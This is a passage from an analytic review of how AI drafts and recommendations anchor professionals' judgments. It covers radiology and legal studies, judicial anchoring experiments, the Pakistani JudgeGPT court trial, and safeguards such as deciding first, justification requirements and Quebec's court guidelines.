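There is more evidence about errors that AI adds than about things it leaves out. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. For the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only about three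 readers, so the difference between groups could be due to a few individuals as much as to experience.

Reliance may also change as people get used to a system. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-generated reports. The share of reports they approved without revision rose considerably over time, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which reports they could trust, or may have checked less.

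Radiologists also use AI drafts in live practice. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues found radiologists documented X-rays more efficiently with AI drafts while clinical quality held steady. This is good evidence about ordinary performance but little evidence about how often radiologists catch a draft's mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any.

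### Summaries and highlighting in legal work

Experiments with legal documents are rarer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 American law students to read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned each student a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the complaint's text, both or neither.

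A reader who relies on a summary instead of the document won't see the facts the summary leaves out. Highlighting keeps the whole document on the page, so a reader may still come across an unmarked sentence on the way to a marked one. The marks could draw attention away from the rest of the text, but in a parallel study with the same participants, the researchers found that students divided their time between the sections of a complaint in the same way with or without highlighting.

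Accuracy ranged only from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. The researchers' statistical test rules out a difference of more than about 7 percentage points between the best and worst groups. Highlighting alone cut the average working time from 1,338 to 941 seconds, or about 30%. Summaries alone saved no time, and adding them to the highlighting reduced its benefit.

The experiment by Nielsen and colleagues does not show that summaries are harmless, because it did not measure errors of commission or omission in AI text. It used only summaries that two attorneys had both judged ready for publication, a standard that 58 of 100 met. The full complaint was always on screen, and many questions concerned details that no one-sentence summary could contain, such as the state in a company's address. The students had to consult the complaint, so an omission could hardly mislead them.

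One of its results does bear on anchoring. The summaries presented the plaintiff's allegations as facts, for example that the defendant had discriminated against him because of his race. Yet when the students rated whether the plaintiff should win, those who had seen the summaries were no more favourable to him than those who had not. A single slanted sentence may be too little to matter when the reader has the document. The sentence also added nothing to the slant, because the complaint made the same allegations at length.

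### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The largest experiment with radiologists seems to show the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

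By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's still shrank by 18.3%, which corresponds roughly to an anchoring index of 0.18.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. In simplified form:

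log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

An ideal reasoner would have b, the weight given to the AI, and d, the weight given to her own reading, both equal to 1. A radiologist whose b is smaller than her d gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists' answers fitted this pattern.

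The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray and so partly overlapped. An example with invented figures shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. Because most of that evidence overlaps with her own, the correct multiplier is only 1.5, which would bring her to 27%. She ignores the overlap but gives the AI half weight, so she multiplies the odds by 2 and ends at 33%, which is too far towards the AI even though she underweighted it.

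In the researchers' model, people who only gave the AI's predictions too little weight would still get some benefit from them, but double counting can make assistance harmful. In the experiment, predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. An adjudicator could double count in the same way by treating an AI draft that agreed with her first impression as a second opinion, when both came from the same file.

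### Too little weight on a score and too much on a text

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases, while the experiments with planted errors tested what happens when the AI is wrong. A doctor who gives an AI half the weight it deserves will ignore much of its good advice and still accept some of its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, although they often gave in to wrong answers that came with a supporting source.

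The form of the AI's output may also affect how much professionals rely on it. A radiologist who sees a probability still has to produce her own assessment, so she may start from her own reading and adjust towards the AI's. A doctor editing a drafted reply starts from the AI's text and adjusts towards her own view. If both adjust too little, the radiologist relies too little on the AI and the doctor too much. The reasons given in the draft may also make the doctor more likely to accept its conclusions.

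This explanation is plausible but largely untested. None of these experiments gave professionals the same AI conclusion as a score in one condition and as a finished text in another. *Augmentation or erosion?* also considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. It is also uncertain whether the radiologists started from their own reading, because only one of the three versions of the experiment always had them assess a patient without the AI before seeing its prediction.

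The mammogram experiment is also hard to account for with any explanation that depends on prose, because its suggestions were categories with no arguments, and radiologists still made many errors by following them. Perhaps the categories had this effect because a category can serve as the final answer, whereas a probability has to be turned into one. In that case, the words "appeal denied" could anchor an adjudicator even if the draft gave no reasons. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly giving professionals the same recommendation as a probability, a bare answer or a complete draft, and counting how many errors of each kind remain.

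## Evidence from judges: anchoring studies and a field trial of AI assistance

Judges might resist a draft's conclusions better than doctors or data analysts do, because they spend much of their working lives hearing two sides argue for opposite results, and the law often requires them to disregard things they have heard. Researchers have tested anchoring in sitting judges for more than twenty years, but nearly always with numbers rather than drafts. The first large field trial of generative AI in courts gave judges an assistant to consult rather than a finished draft.

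### A worthless motion

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five cognitive illusions, including anchoring. In the anchoring test, the judges said how much compensation they would award a plaintiff. Some of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the claim fell short of the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court. The researchers later called the motion frivolous in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog.

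Judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, while those who ruled on it awarded $882,000, or 29% less. The second average was (1,249 − 882) ÷ (1,249 − 75), or 31%, of the way from the first to the $75,000 anchor, close to the anchoring index of 0.36 in the wheel of fortune experiment. The medians were closer together, at $1 million and $882,000, so a few very large awards probably explain part of the gap between the averages.

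A judge could see that the motion had no merit and still award less after reading it. An adjudicator who rejects a draft's outcome may likewise still be influenced by it, although a dollar figure is much simpler to absorb than a line of reasoning.

### Sentencing demands

German researchers, including Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, ran a series of experiments on prison sentences. In the experiment described earlier, the two demands differed by 22 months and the resulting sentences by almost 8, so the anchoring index is again about 0.36.

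Prosecutors normally ask for more when the crime is worse, so a judge who moves towards a prosecutor's demand may be responding sensibly to the information it contains. The experiments that Englich, Mussweiler and Strack published in 2006 are the best known of the series because they removed this explanation. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in the series, including professional judges, moved towards the prosecutor's demand even when they knew that it had been generated at random. Suggestions from a journalist and from a computer science student also had an effect.

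The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, an article on an Australian legal website, reports that a journalist's question led to 32% longer sentences. It gives increases of 28%, 50% and 60% for three studies of prosecutors' demands. These percentages are hard to compare because a wider gap between the high and low anchors produces a larger percentage even if judges are equally susceptible.

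### Caps, television and the unit of measurement

Rachlinski and colleagues ran four further studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on awards, although legislators introduce caps to hold awards down. A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a television court show also affected the amount. Judges gave different sentences for the same crimes depending on the order of the cases, and shorter sentences when they had to set them in months instead of years.

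The result for months and years is the oddest of the four because nobody suggested a longer or shorter term. It fits the scale-distortion account of anchoring, since two judges who agree about how serious a crime is could give different sentences only because one was thinking in months rather than years.

More broadly, Rachlinski and colleagues think that judges construct a sentence or award while deciding, out of whatever is in front of them. The legal system assumes instead that each case has a correct number, which judges measure with some error. The outcome in a judgment call could be constructed in the same way. An adjudicator with no settled view on whether a cut from 38 hours to 20 is good cause for quitting has to construct one, and a draft supplies material for it. But she is choosing between two outcomes under a legal test, which leaves less room for stray influences than choosing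 a figure anywhere between zero and several million dollars.

### The pooled evidence

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of numerical decisions in law, with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. They separated studies that had a control group from those that did not:

| Type of study | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a control group | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.73 |
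| Without a control group | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.12 |

Studies without a control group have to compare one anchor with another, such as a high demand with a low one. The two anchors can shift answers in opposite directions, which probably explains the larger effect. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 means that a person who saw a high anchor would give a higher figure than a person who saw none about 66% of the time. If the anchor had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

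The two averages lie on either side of the 0.825 in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, so legal decisions don't seem to be an exception. Both averages are probably somewhat too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

Much of the research behind these figures used laypeople acting as jurors, so the figures do not describe judges in particular. The researchers found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the legal relevance of the anchor affect its strength. It is therefore still unclear whether judges resist anchors better than other people. The two experiments with judges for which an index can be calculated give about the same value as the wheel of fortune experiment. This is discouraging, but three numbers from very different tasks are a weak basis for comparison.

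Bystranowski and colleagues also cite observational studies that found anchoring in real rulings. These studies are weaker evidence than the experiments. Prosecutors ask for longer sentences in worse cases, so a judge who looked only at the crime and ignored the prosecutor's demand would still appear to follow it.

### Who wins and how much

Nearly all of this research concerns how much money to award or how many months to impose. Psychologists' models of such decisions suggest that deciding who wins is a separate step. In Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna's model, as described by Bystranowski and colleagues, jurors first decide whether the plaintiff deserves damages, then whether the damages should be low, medium or high, and finally what number fits. Anchors mainly affect the last step. In Reid Hastie's model, decision-makers form a general intention to compensate or punish before an anchor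 influences them.

If these models are right, the experiments with numbers don't test the most important part of a draft ruling, the pages of reasons that precede the decision. The words "appeal denied" bear on the first step, while the reasons bear on how the adjudicator understands the facts. A figure such as $75,000 hardly affects that understanding. In one experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, raising the plaintiff's demand increased the damages participants awarded without changing how severe they thought the harm was.

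This doesn't make drafts any safer, since even openly random anchors had an effect. The experiments show that judicial training and experience do not remove anchoring, but they don't estimate how often a draft changes an outcome.

### Judges given an algorithm's recommendation

Some American judges receive recommendations from risk-assessment software when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A recommended decision resembles a draft's conclusion more closely than a number does. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70% of the time. In several other studies, judges often overrode the software.

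Nobody assigned the software's recommendations at random, so the 70% is only an agreement rate and does not measure the software's influence.

Overriding the software can make decisions better or worse. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which both those who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse departed from its recommendations. The judges who did better were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult, which suggests that they were using relevant information from the rest of the file. Those who did worse more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will commit an offence or fail to appear.

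### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a trial with 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani district courts, about half of the country's trial judiciary. Working with the judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

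Judges volunteered for the programme, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The last two columns show how much more each group used the assistant than the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
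| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

In a survey after the course, 55% of the control group said that they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher in the group with targeted training. For most outcomes, the trial therefore compares judges who used AI more with judges who used it less.

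The number of judges and other account holders who logged in to JudgeGPT each month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, perhaps because newer commercial chatbots had overtaken it.

### Cases resolved

Courts with more JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received the assistant and targeted training in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had, equal to 6.3% of the average district's total.

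This result depends less on random assignment than the rest of the trial does. Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments in economics, they randomly chose 487 of the first 979 volunteers to receive JudgeGPT in early 2024, while the other 492 had to wait until September. A district's share of early users therefore depended partly on chance and partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and courts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts beforehand, which eases this concern. But the number of cases that Pakistan's district courts closed rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and if that rise was uneven across districts,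 it could distort the comparison.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. If a 20% share of users raises a court's output by 6.3%, each user must resolve about 32% more cases. The average judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month, so each user would need to resolve more than eight extra cases a week. Judges with targeted training submitted only about five prompts a week in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to yield more than one extra ruling, which seems unlikely. The course itself may have helped, since the judges who were still waiting had not yet taken any course, and the general course that served as a placebo did not begin until February 2025. The data may also contain an error, because a summary table gives values of up to 48 for the share of judges treated, which cannot exceed 1. A real increase is plausible, but the 6.3% estimate is not very reliable.

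### Appeals

Losing parties did not appeal more often, as they might have if judges were working faster by being careless. On average, parties appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to JudgeGPT, the rate fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000, or under 1%. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive because it is borderline significant and is no longer significant under their strictest corrections for testing several outcomes.

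The estimate is quite precise evidence against an increase in appeals, since its confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 0.02 appeals per 1,000 at median exposure. But it comes from the same comparison of districts as the case counts and has the same weaknesses.

### What happened to the written opinions

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions written by participating judges before and after the intervention. Detection software classified 15% of the text in the control group's later opinions as AI-generated. JudgeGPT with targeted training raised this share by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, and JudgeGPT with general training raised it by an estimated 28 points. Both estimates are imprecise because only 191 judges had usable data, and a stricter test did not rule out that neither treatment had any effect. The opinions' length and readability did not change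 detectably.

To rate quality, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the intervention and one from after, without labels showing which was which. The model rated their clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later opinion higher 42% of the time in the control group and about 59% of the time among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. The confidence interval for this 17-point difference runs from roughly zero to 34 points.

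Two experienced Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model about which opinion was better 70.6% of the time, and with each other 73.0% of the time. The model is thus nearly as good a judge of these texts as a second lawyer would be, but the lawyers' agreement is not a very firm standard, since guessing would produce 50% agreement.

A larger problem is that the raters saw only the two finished opinions, not the case files, so an opinion that left out crucial testimony would have read just as well. In the invented benefit appeal, the AI's draft would probably score highly on clarity and reasoning, because only someone who knew that the claimant had asked for a transfer would see its defect. The judges also supplied the opinions as part of their coursework, so the sample may not represent their ordinary rulings.

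### What judges asked the assistant to do

The researchers used a language model to classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. On average, 40% of a judge's conversations included general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. Another 17% involved improving text the judge had already written, 15% writing new text and 12% finding legal sources. Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarizing text and away from general legal questions.

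In 8% of conversations, judges asked how to decide a particular case. One described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" More broadly, the researchers classified 18% of conversations as substantive delegation, in which the judge left the outcome, the reasoning or the writing of the opinion largely to JudgeGPT. These are the conversations in which it could have anchored the judge on a conclusion.

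Conversations in which judges delegated something substantive were rare compared with the number of rulings. Judges with targeted training each submitted a little over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or roughly 75 conversations at an average of 2.8 prompts per conversation. If 18% of those delegated something substantive, each judge had about 14 such conversations while deciding more than 1,000 cases.

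### Why the trial cannot settle whether judges were anchored

Suppose that in 10 of those 14 conversations the judge adopted the assistant's conclusion and would have adopted the opposite one if the assistant had suggested it. The flip rate would be about 71 points, as high as among the farm analysts. But anchoring would affect only about 1% of the judge's rulings, and none of the trial's measures could detect a change that small.

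More use of the assistant would not have solved the problem. The researchers randomized access to JudgeGPT but not its suggestions. If a judge asked about bail and then granted it in line with the answer, there was no similar judge to compare with who had asked the same question and received the opposite answer. The researchers also classified conversations using only the judges' prompts, not the assistant's replies, so the trial does not measure how often judges agreed with the assistant.

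Because access to JudgeGPT was assigned at random, the researchers could have used records of each judge's decisions to check the narrower question of whether judges with access granted bail or ruled for plaintiffs more often than judges without it. The reported results do not include this comparison. A difference would have shown that access changed outcomes, but finding none would have been harder to interpret, because the assistant could have shifted some cases towards plaintiffs and as many towards defendants without changing the average.

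Appeal rates cannot settle whether an AI assistant changes the outcomes of cases, because every ruling has a loser. If an assistant reverses the outcome in 100 of 1,000 close cases, there are still about 1,000 losing parties. If 2% of them appeal regardless of which side they are on, the court sees 20 appeals with or without the assistant. The rate would change only if the new losers were more or less willing to appeal than the parties who would otherwise have lost.

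The decision to appeal also depends on money, legal advice and the apparent chance of winning. A well-written ruling may persuade the losing side that an appeal is hopeless even when the ruling is wrong, so an assistant that improved the prose could reduce appeals without making the decisions better. The appeals in this trial went to other judges within the same trial courts. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet observe reversals by the High Courts, which take years. Reversals would be a better measure of error, though not of anchoring on judgment calls, where an appeal court might uphold either outcome.

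### Evidence against a simple story of harm

The trial is still evidence against the idea that judges given AI will rubber-stamp its output and let their standards visibly collapse. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to look up law and work on text. Their opinions did not become shorter or harder to read, and blinded comparisons favoured the later opinions, if anything. The researchers also scored the opinions for hostility to women and undue reliance on Islamic authority. They found no detectable increase in either, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

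The possible gain in output matters too. Pakistan's district courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024, and waiting years for a ruling harms litigants in a way that anchoring studies don't measure. If AI assistance shortened that wait substantially, some anchoring in close cases might be acceptable, depending on the direction of the assistant's bias and whether anyone was checking for it.

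These findings are consistent with the experiments that used an assigned lean. The farm analysts' work was also mostly competent, so strong anchoring on judgment calls can occur alongside good writing and a steady appeal rate.

The results also concern a tool that responds only when asked. A judge who asks JudgeGPT to explain a limitation period has not seen a proposed outcome. If a system put a complete draft in every file, judges would see one in all 1,000 cases instead of about 14.

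### The missing experiment

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment in which judges or tribunal members revised AI drafts that reached different outcomes in the same case. It also found none that varied a draft's framing or omitted a relevant fact from only some adjudicators' drafts.

One obstacle is that courts could hardly justify, ethically, randomly assigning a draft denial or a draft award to a real claimant's file when the researchers suspect that the draft affects the result. An experiment would have to use invented or closed cases, as Guthrie and colleagues did with their injured plaintiff, and the judges would know that nobody's benefits depended on their answer. Courses like those in the Pakistani trial would be a convenient setting, since more than 95% of the enrolled judges submitted at least one assignment. Having 200 judges revise one draft each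 would be enough to detect a flip rate of about 20 points, far below the 72 points among the farm analysts.

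## What has been tried to keep the editor's judgment independent

Warning people about an assistant's bias is the easiest safeguard to add, but it failed in the experiments with opinionated assistants. Researchers have had more success changing when the editor sees the AI's answer, what she must do before accepting it, and how it appears on the screen. Some courts instead restrict which tasks judges may give to AI.

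### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The safeguard is to hide the draft from the adjudicator until she has recorded a provisional decision, so that she can compare the draft with a view she has already reached.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's predictions along with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the predictions and could revise their diagnoses.

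| Result | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The differences are small, partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, which made agreement easy. A red triangle appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, which allows a sharper test. Findings just above and just below 60% should look about equally convincing on the X-ray, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that threshold suggests that the triangle influenced the radiologists. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's predictions from the start and 11 points when they decided first.

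Something else probably caused part of that 11-point jump. Radiologists who decided first added only 47 findings after seeing the AI's flags, about 4% of what it flagged. The 13-point difference between the two jumps therefore reflects the effect of the order better than either jump alone.

Deciding first took no extra time on average, with both groups spending about 190 seconds per image. But times varied so much between individuals that the study could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

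The radiologists who decided first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Some of this was probably stubbornness, because the AI was more accurate than they were. Deciding first protected them from the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject some of its good advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups (91% and 90%).

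Other studies found that whether the person or the AI judges first matters little for accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, reports average diagnostic accuracy of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment on predicting risk with an algorithm's help. Its results suggest that deciding first can improve how much people rely on the AI without necessarily helping them tell when it is the better judge. The AI's influence can still differ when accuracy is equal, and influence is what matters for a judgment call.

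None of these experiments used adjudicators.

### Why the farm analysts switched anyway

Having a view first did not protect the farm analysts, who changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken. The radiologists did so about 5% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a result in between for pathology experts, who made estimates alone and then with an AI's recommendation. A standard measure for this is the weight of advice:

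weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. The average weight was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate. Time pressure increased the weight. Moving halfway can change an outcome. An adjudicator who rates the strength of a claimant's case at 60 out of 100, and then reads a draft that implies 20, would end at 40 and might deny the appeal.

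Several differences could explain why the radiologists kept their initial judgments and the analysts did not. The radiologists saw a triangle and a confidence score, while the analysts read arguments. The radiologists would also have had to reopen a completed form to change their answers, whereas an analyst might only have mentioned a preference in conversation. Finally, a trained person can often see the right answer on an X-ray, which is not true of a choice between two defensible ways to weight farms. No experiment has separated these explanations. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an adjudicator who "has a view" will keep it after reading three pages of good reasons against it.

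A firmer commitment to a position before the AI writes any text might help. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would discuss the topic but would not write text until the person's essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. AI wording made up 27% of that group's final essays on average, compared with 47% for people with an ordinary chatbot.

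The delay in getting the chatbot's writing help may have mattered more than having to state a position first. For another group, Su and colleagues unlocked the writing function at times copied from the group that had to state a position, regardless of what the writers had done. AI wording made up 25% of this group's essays, although most of those who received the function had not yet stated a position and an argument when it unlocked. The comparison is imperfect because this group was recruited separately and 34 of its 94 members never received the function, compared with 9 of 107 in the group that had to state a position.

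Stating a position first may also have a drawback, since essays by people who had to do so contained fewer counterarguments than essays written with the ordinary chatbot. An adjudicator who commits to a denial before she opens the draft could likewise become less interested in the case for an award. The study measured AI wording but not whether anyone changed sides, so it is also unclear whether the essays' conclusions were more independent.

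Participants who had to commit spent about 28 minutes writing, compared with 23 for those using the ordinary chatbot. They made up the time in a later task, when they looked for errors in AI-written passages without help and finished nearly five minutes faster, but they did not find significantly more of the errors. An appeals officer would recover the time only if her own analysis made the draft quicker to check.

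### Making the case for the other side

Psychologists had a remedy for anchoring long before editors worked with AI drafts. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who first listed arguments against that price moved less towards it. The researchers call this considering the opposite. If anchors work by directing attention, looking for reasons against one should bring other facts to mind.

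In the invented benefit appeal, the adjudicator would read the draft denial and then write down the best reasons for an award. This could lead her back to the hearing record, where she would find the request for a transfer. But with thirty appeals on her list, she might put little thought into the reasons.

An AI system could do part of this work by setting out the best case for each option, or by producing two complete drafts with opposite outcomes. Two drafts are especially useful for revealing omissions. A draft in favor of an award would likely include the transfer request, because it is the claimant's best fact, and an adjudicator who has read it there can see that the denial leaves it out. The farm analysts mostly heard one side of each choice, and paired drafts are meant to correct that problem.

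Two drafts could, however, still anchor the adjudicator on a shared framing, even if they leave the outcome open. For example, both might discuss whether the claimant left available work and never reach good cause. The system might also write a better draft for the side it favours by default. And when one answer is clearly right, a fluent draft for the wrong side could do harm. This risk is hard to dismiss because readers in Song and colleagues' chest-imaging study accepted more wrong diagnoses when the rationale was better.

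Reading order could also affect adjudicators' decisions. An experimenter could measure this by giving every adjudicator both drafts in random order and calculating how often the decision changes depending on which draft comes first. If the safeguard worked perfectly, that rate would be zero.

A search up to early December 2026 found no such experiment, with adjudicators or anyone else, so it is also unknown how much longer reading two drafts takes than reading one. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a related design, in which the AI compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. But that trial measured accuracy on diagnostic cases and did not compare the design with a single AI opinion.

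### Steps that force people to think

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos popularised a broader approach, "cognitive forcing functions", in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These are steps meant to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's advice, such as making them ask for it, wait for it or decide before seeing it. People who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues note that participants in such studies were mostly laypeople, and that these methods tend to take extra time.

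Researchers have more recently tested the idea on text. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had 129 university students write a short proposal for a data analysis and then gave each of them eight AI suggestions for revising it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief justification for each decision.

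Students who had to justify their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. Both groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% and 81%, not a significant difference), so the requirement made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more reluctant to accept any. This is one of the better results for any safeguard because the students were assigned at random and the flaws were known.

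The justifications were often thin. One student accepted the invented theory because extra evidence is "always nice". Others repeated the benefits that the AI had promised, and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. Writing even a brief justification may slow people down enough to notice an obvious problem. It is less likely to help with a judgment call, where the AI's argument is good and the editor can repeat it, as most of the farm analysts did.

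A justification for each suggestion also directs attention only to what the AI wrote. It might be better to ask which evidence a draft ruling leaves out, but Tao and colleagues did not test anything like this.

Requiring justifications added considerable time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions rose from about two minutes to nearly five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per decision. An adjudicator who had to justify 40 passages at that rate would need another 15 minutes per ruling. An agency could limit the requirement to the findings and reasons that decide the case, but someone would have to identify them first, and if the AI did so, it would again determine which points counted as important.

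*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupts reviewers earlier, at the AI's plan for a document. The 214 participants reviewed the plan along with the draft. Depending on their group, they either clicked to proceed or first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, "what if" scenarios, or both. For a ruling, the plan is a sensible place to interrupt because it shows which question the AI has chosen to address before the editor reads three pages of prose that make that choice look natural.

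Telling people more about the AI is a milder intervention. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied less on an AI after seeing a description of its values. This is more encouraging than the failed warnings, but people who rely less on a text may still be just as influenced by it. No one has tried any of these designs with adjudicators.

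### Comments attached to a passage

Chatbots usually return a whole rewritten passage, which makes it easy to accept every change at once. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) tested placing short AI comments beside the sentences they concern, as a colleague might in a shared document. "Anchored" here means attached to a place in the text and doesn't refer to the psychological effect, although the design might reduce that effect.

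Twenty-two university students revised essays using both the comments and a chat window. They corrected grammar, word choice and style in some tasks and worked on the argument's structure in others.

| Measure | Chat window | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language tasks | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure tasks | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, language tasks | 22.5% | 6.8% |

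The students pasted less text at a time when working with comments, in both kinds of task. They also changed less of the essay when correcting language, but the share they changed did not differ significantly when they revised the argument. The second finding is less reassuring, since a ruling's outcome depends on its argument.

Task times were similar, but Lou and colleagues capped each task at eight minutes, which ruled out a large difference. The students rated the effort much higher with comments (73 out of 100, against 41). They also felt more in control and more like the main contributor, but this is weak evidence of independence given how confidently the farm analysts claimed the recommendations as their own.

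The experiment did not test whether the students adopted the AI's conclusions, and nobody seems to have repeated it with adjudicators. The AI also commented on a person's text, whereas with draft rulings a person edits the AI's text. This reversal may be the design's main attraction for a court, because an adjudicator who writes the ruling and gets only comments from the AI never sees "appeal denied" as somebody else's finished answer.

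Omissions fit this design awkwardly because each comment needs a passage to attach to, and the missing transfer request has none. The AI could attach a comment to the sentence about the claimant's resignation, but only if it had noticed the omission.

### The Quebec courts' rules

Courts can also restrict what judges hand over to AI. On 31 August 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted common guidelines, the *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They recommend that judges not use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, decide the outcome or write any part of the reasons.

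Under the Quebec courts' guidelines, judges may consider using AI for purely linguistic revision of texts they have already written, but not of draft judgments, which are expressly excluded. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) lists linguistic revision among the permitted tasks, which could wrongly suggest that a judge may write a ruling and have AI polish it. The guidelines also advise judges not to give AI tools any draft judgments or notes on current cases, to protect confidentiality.

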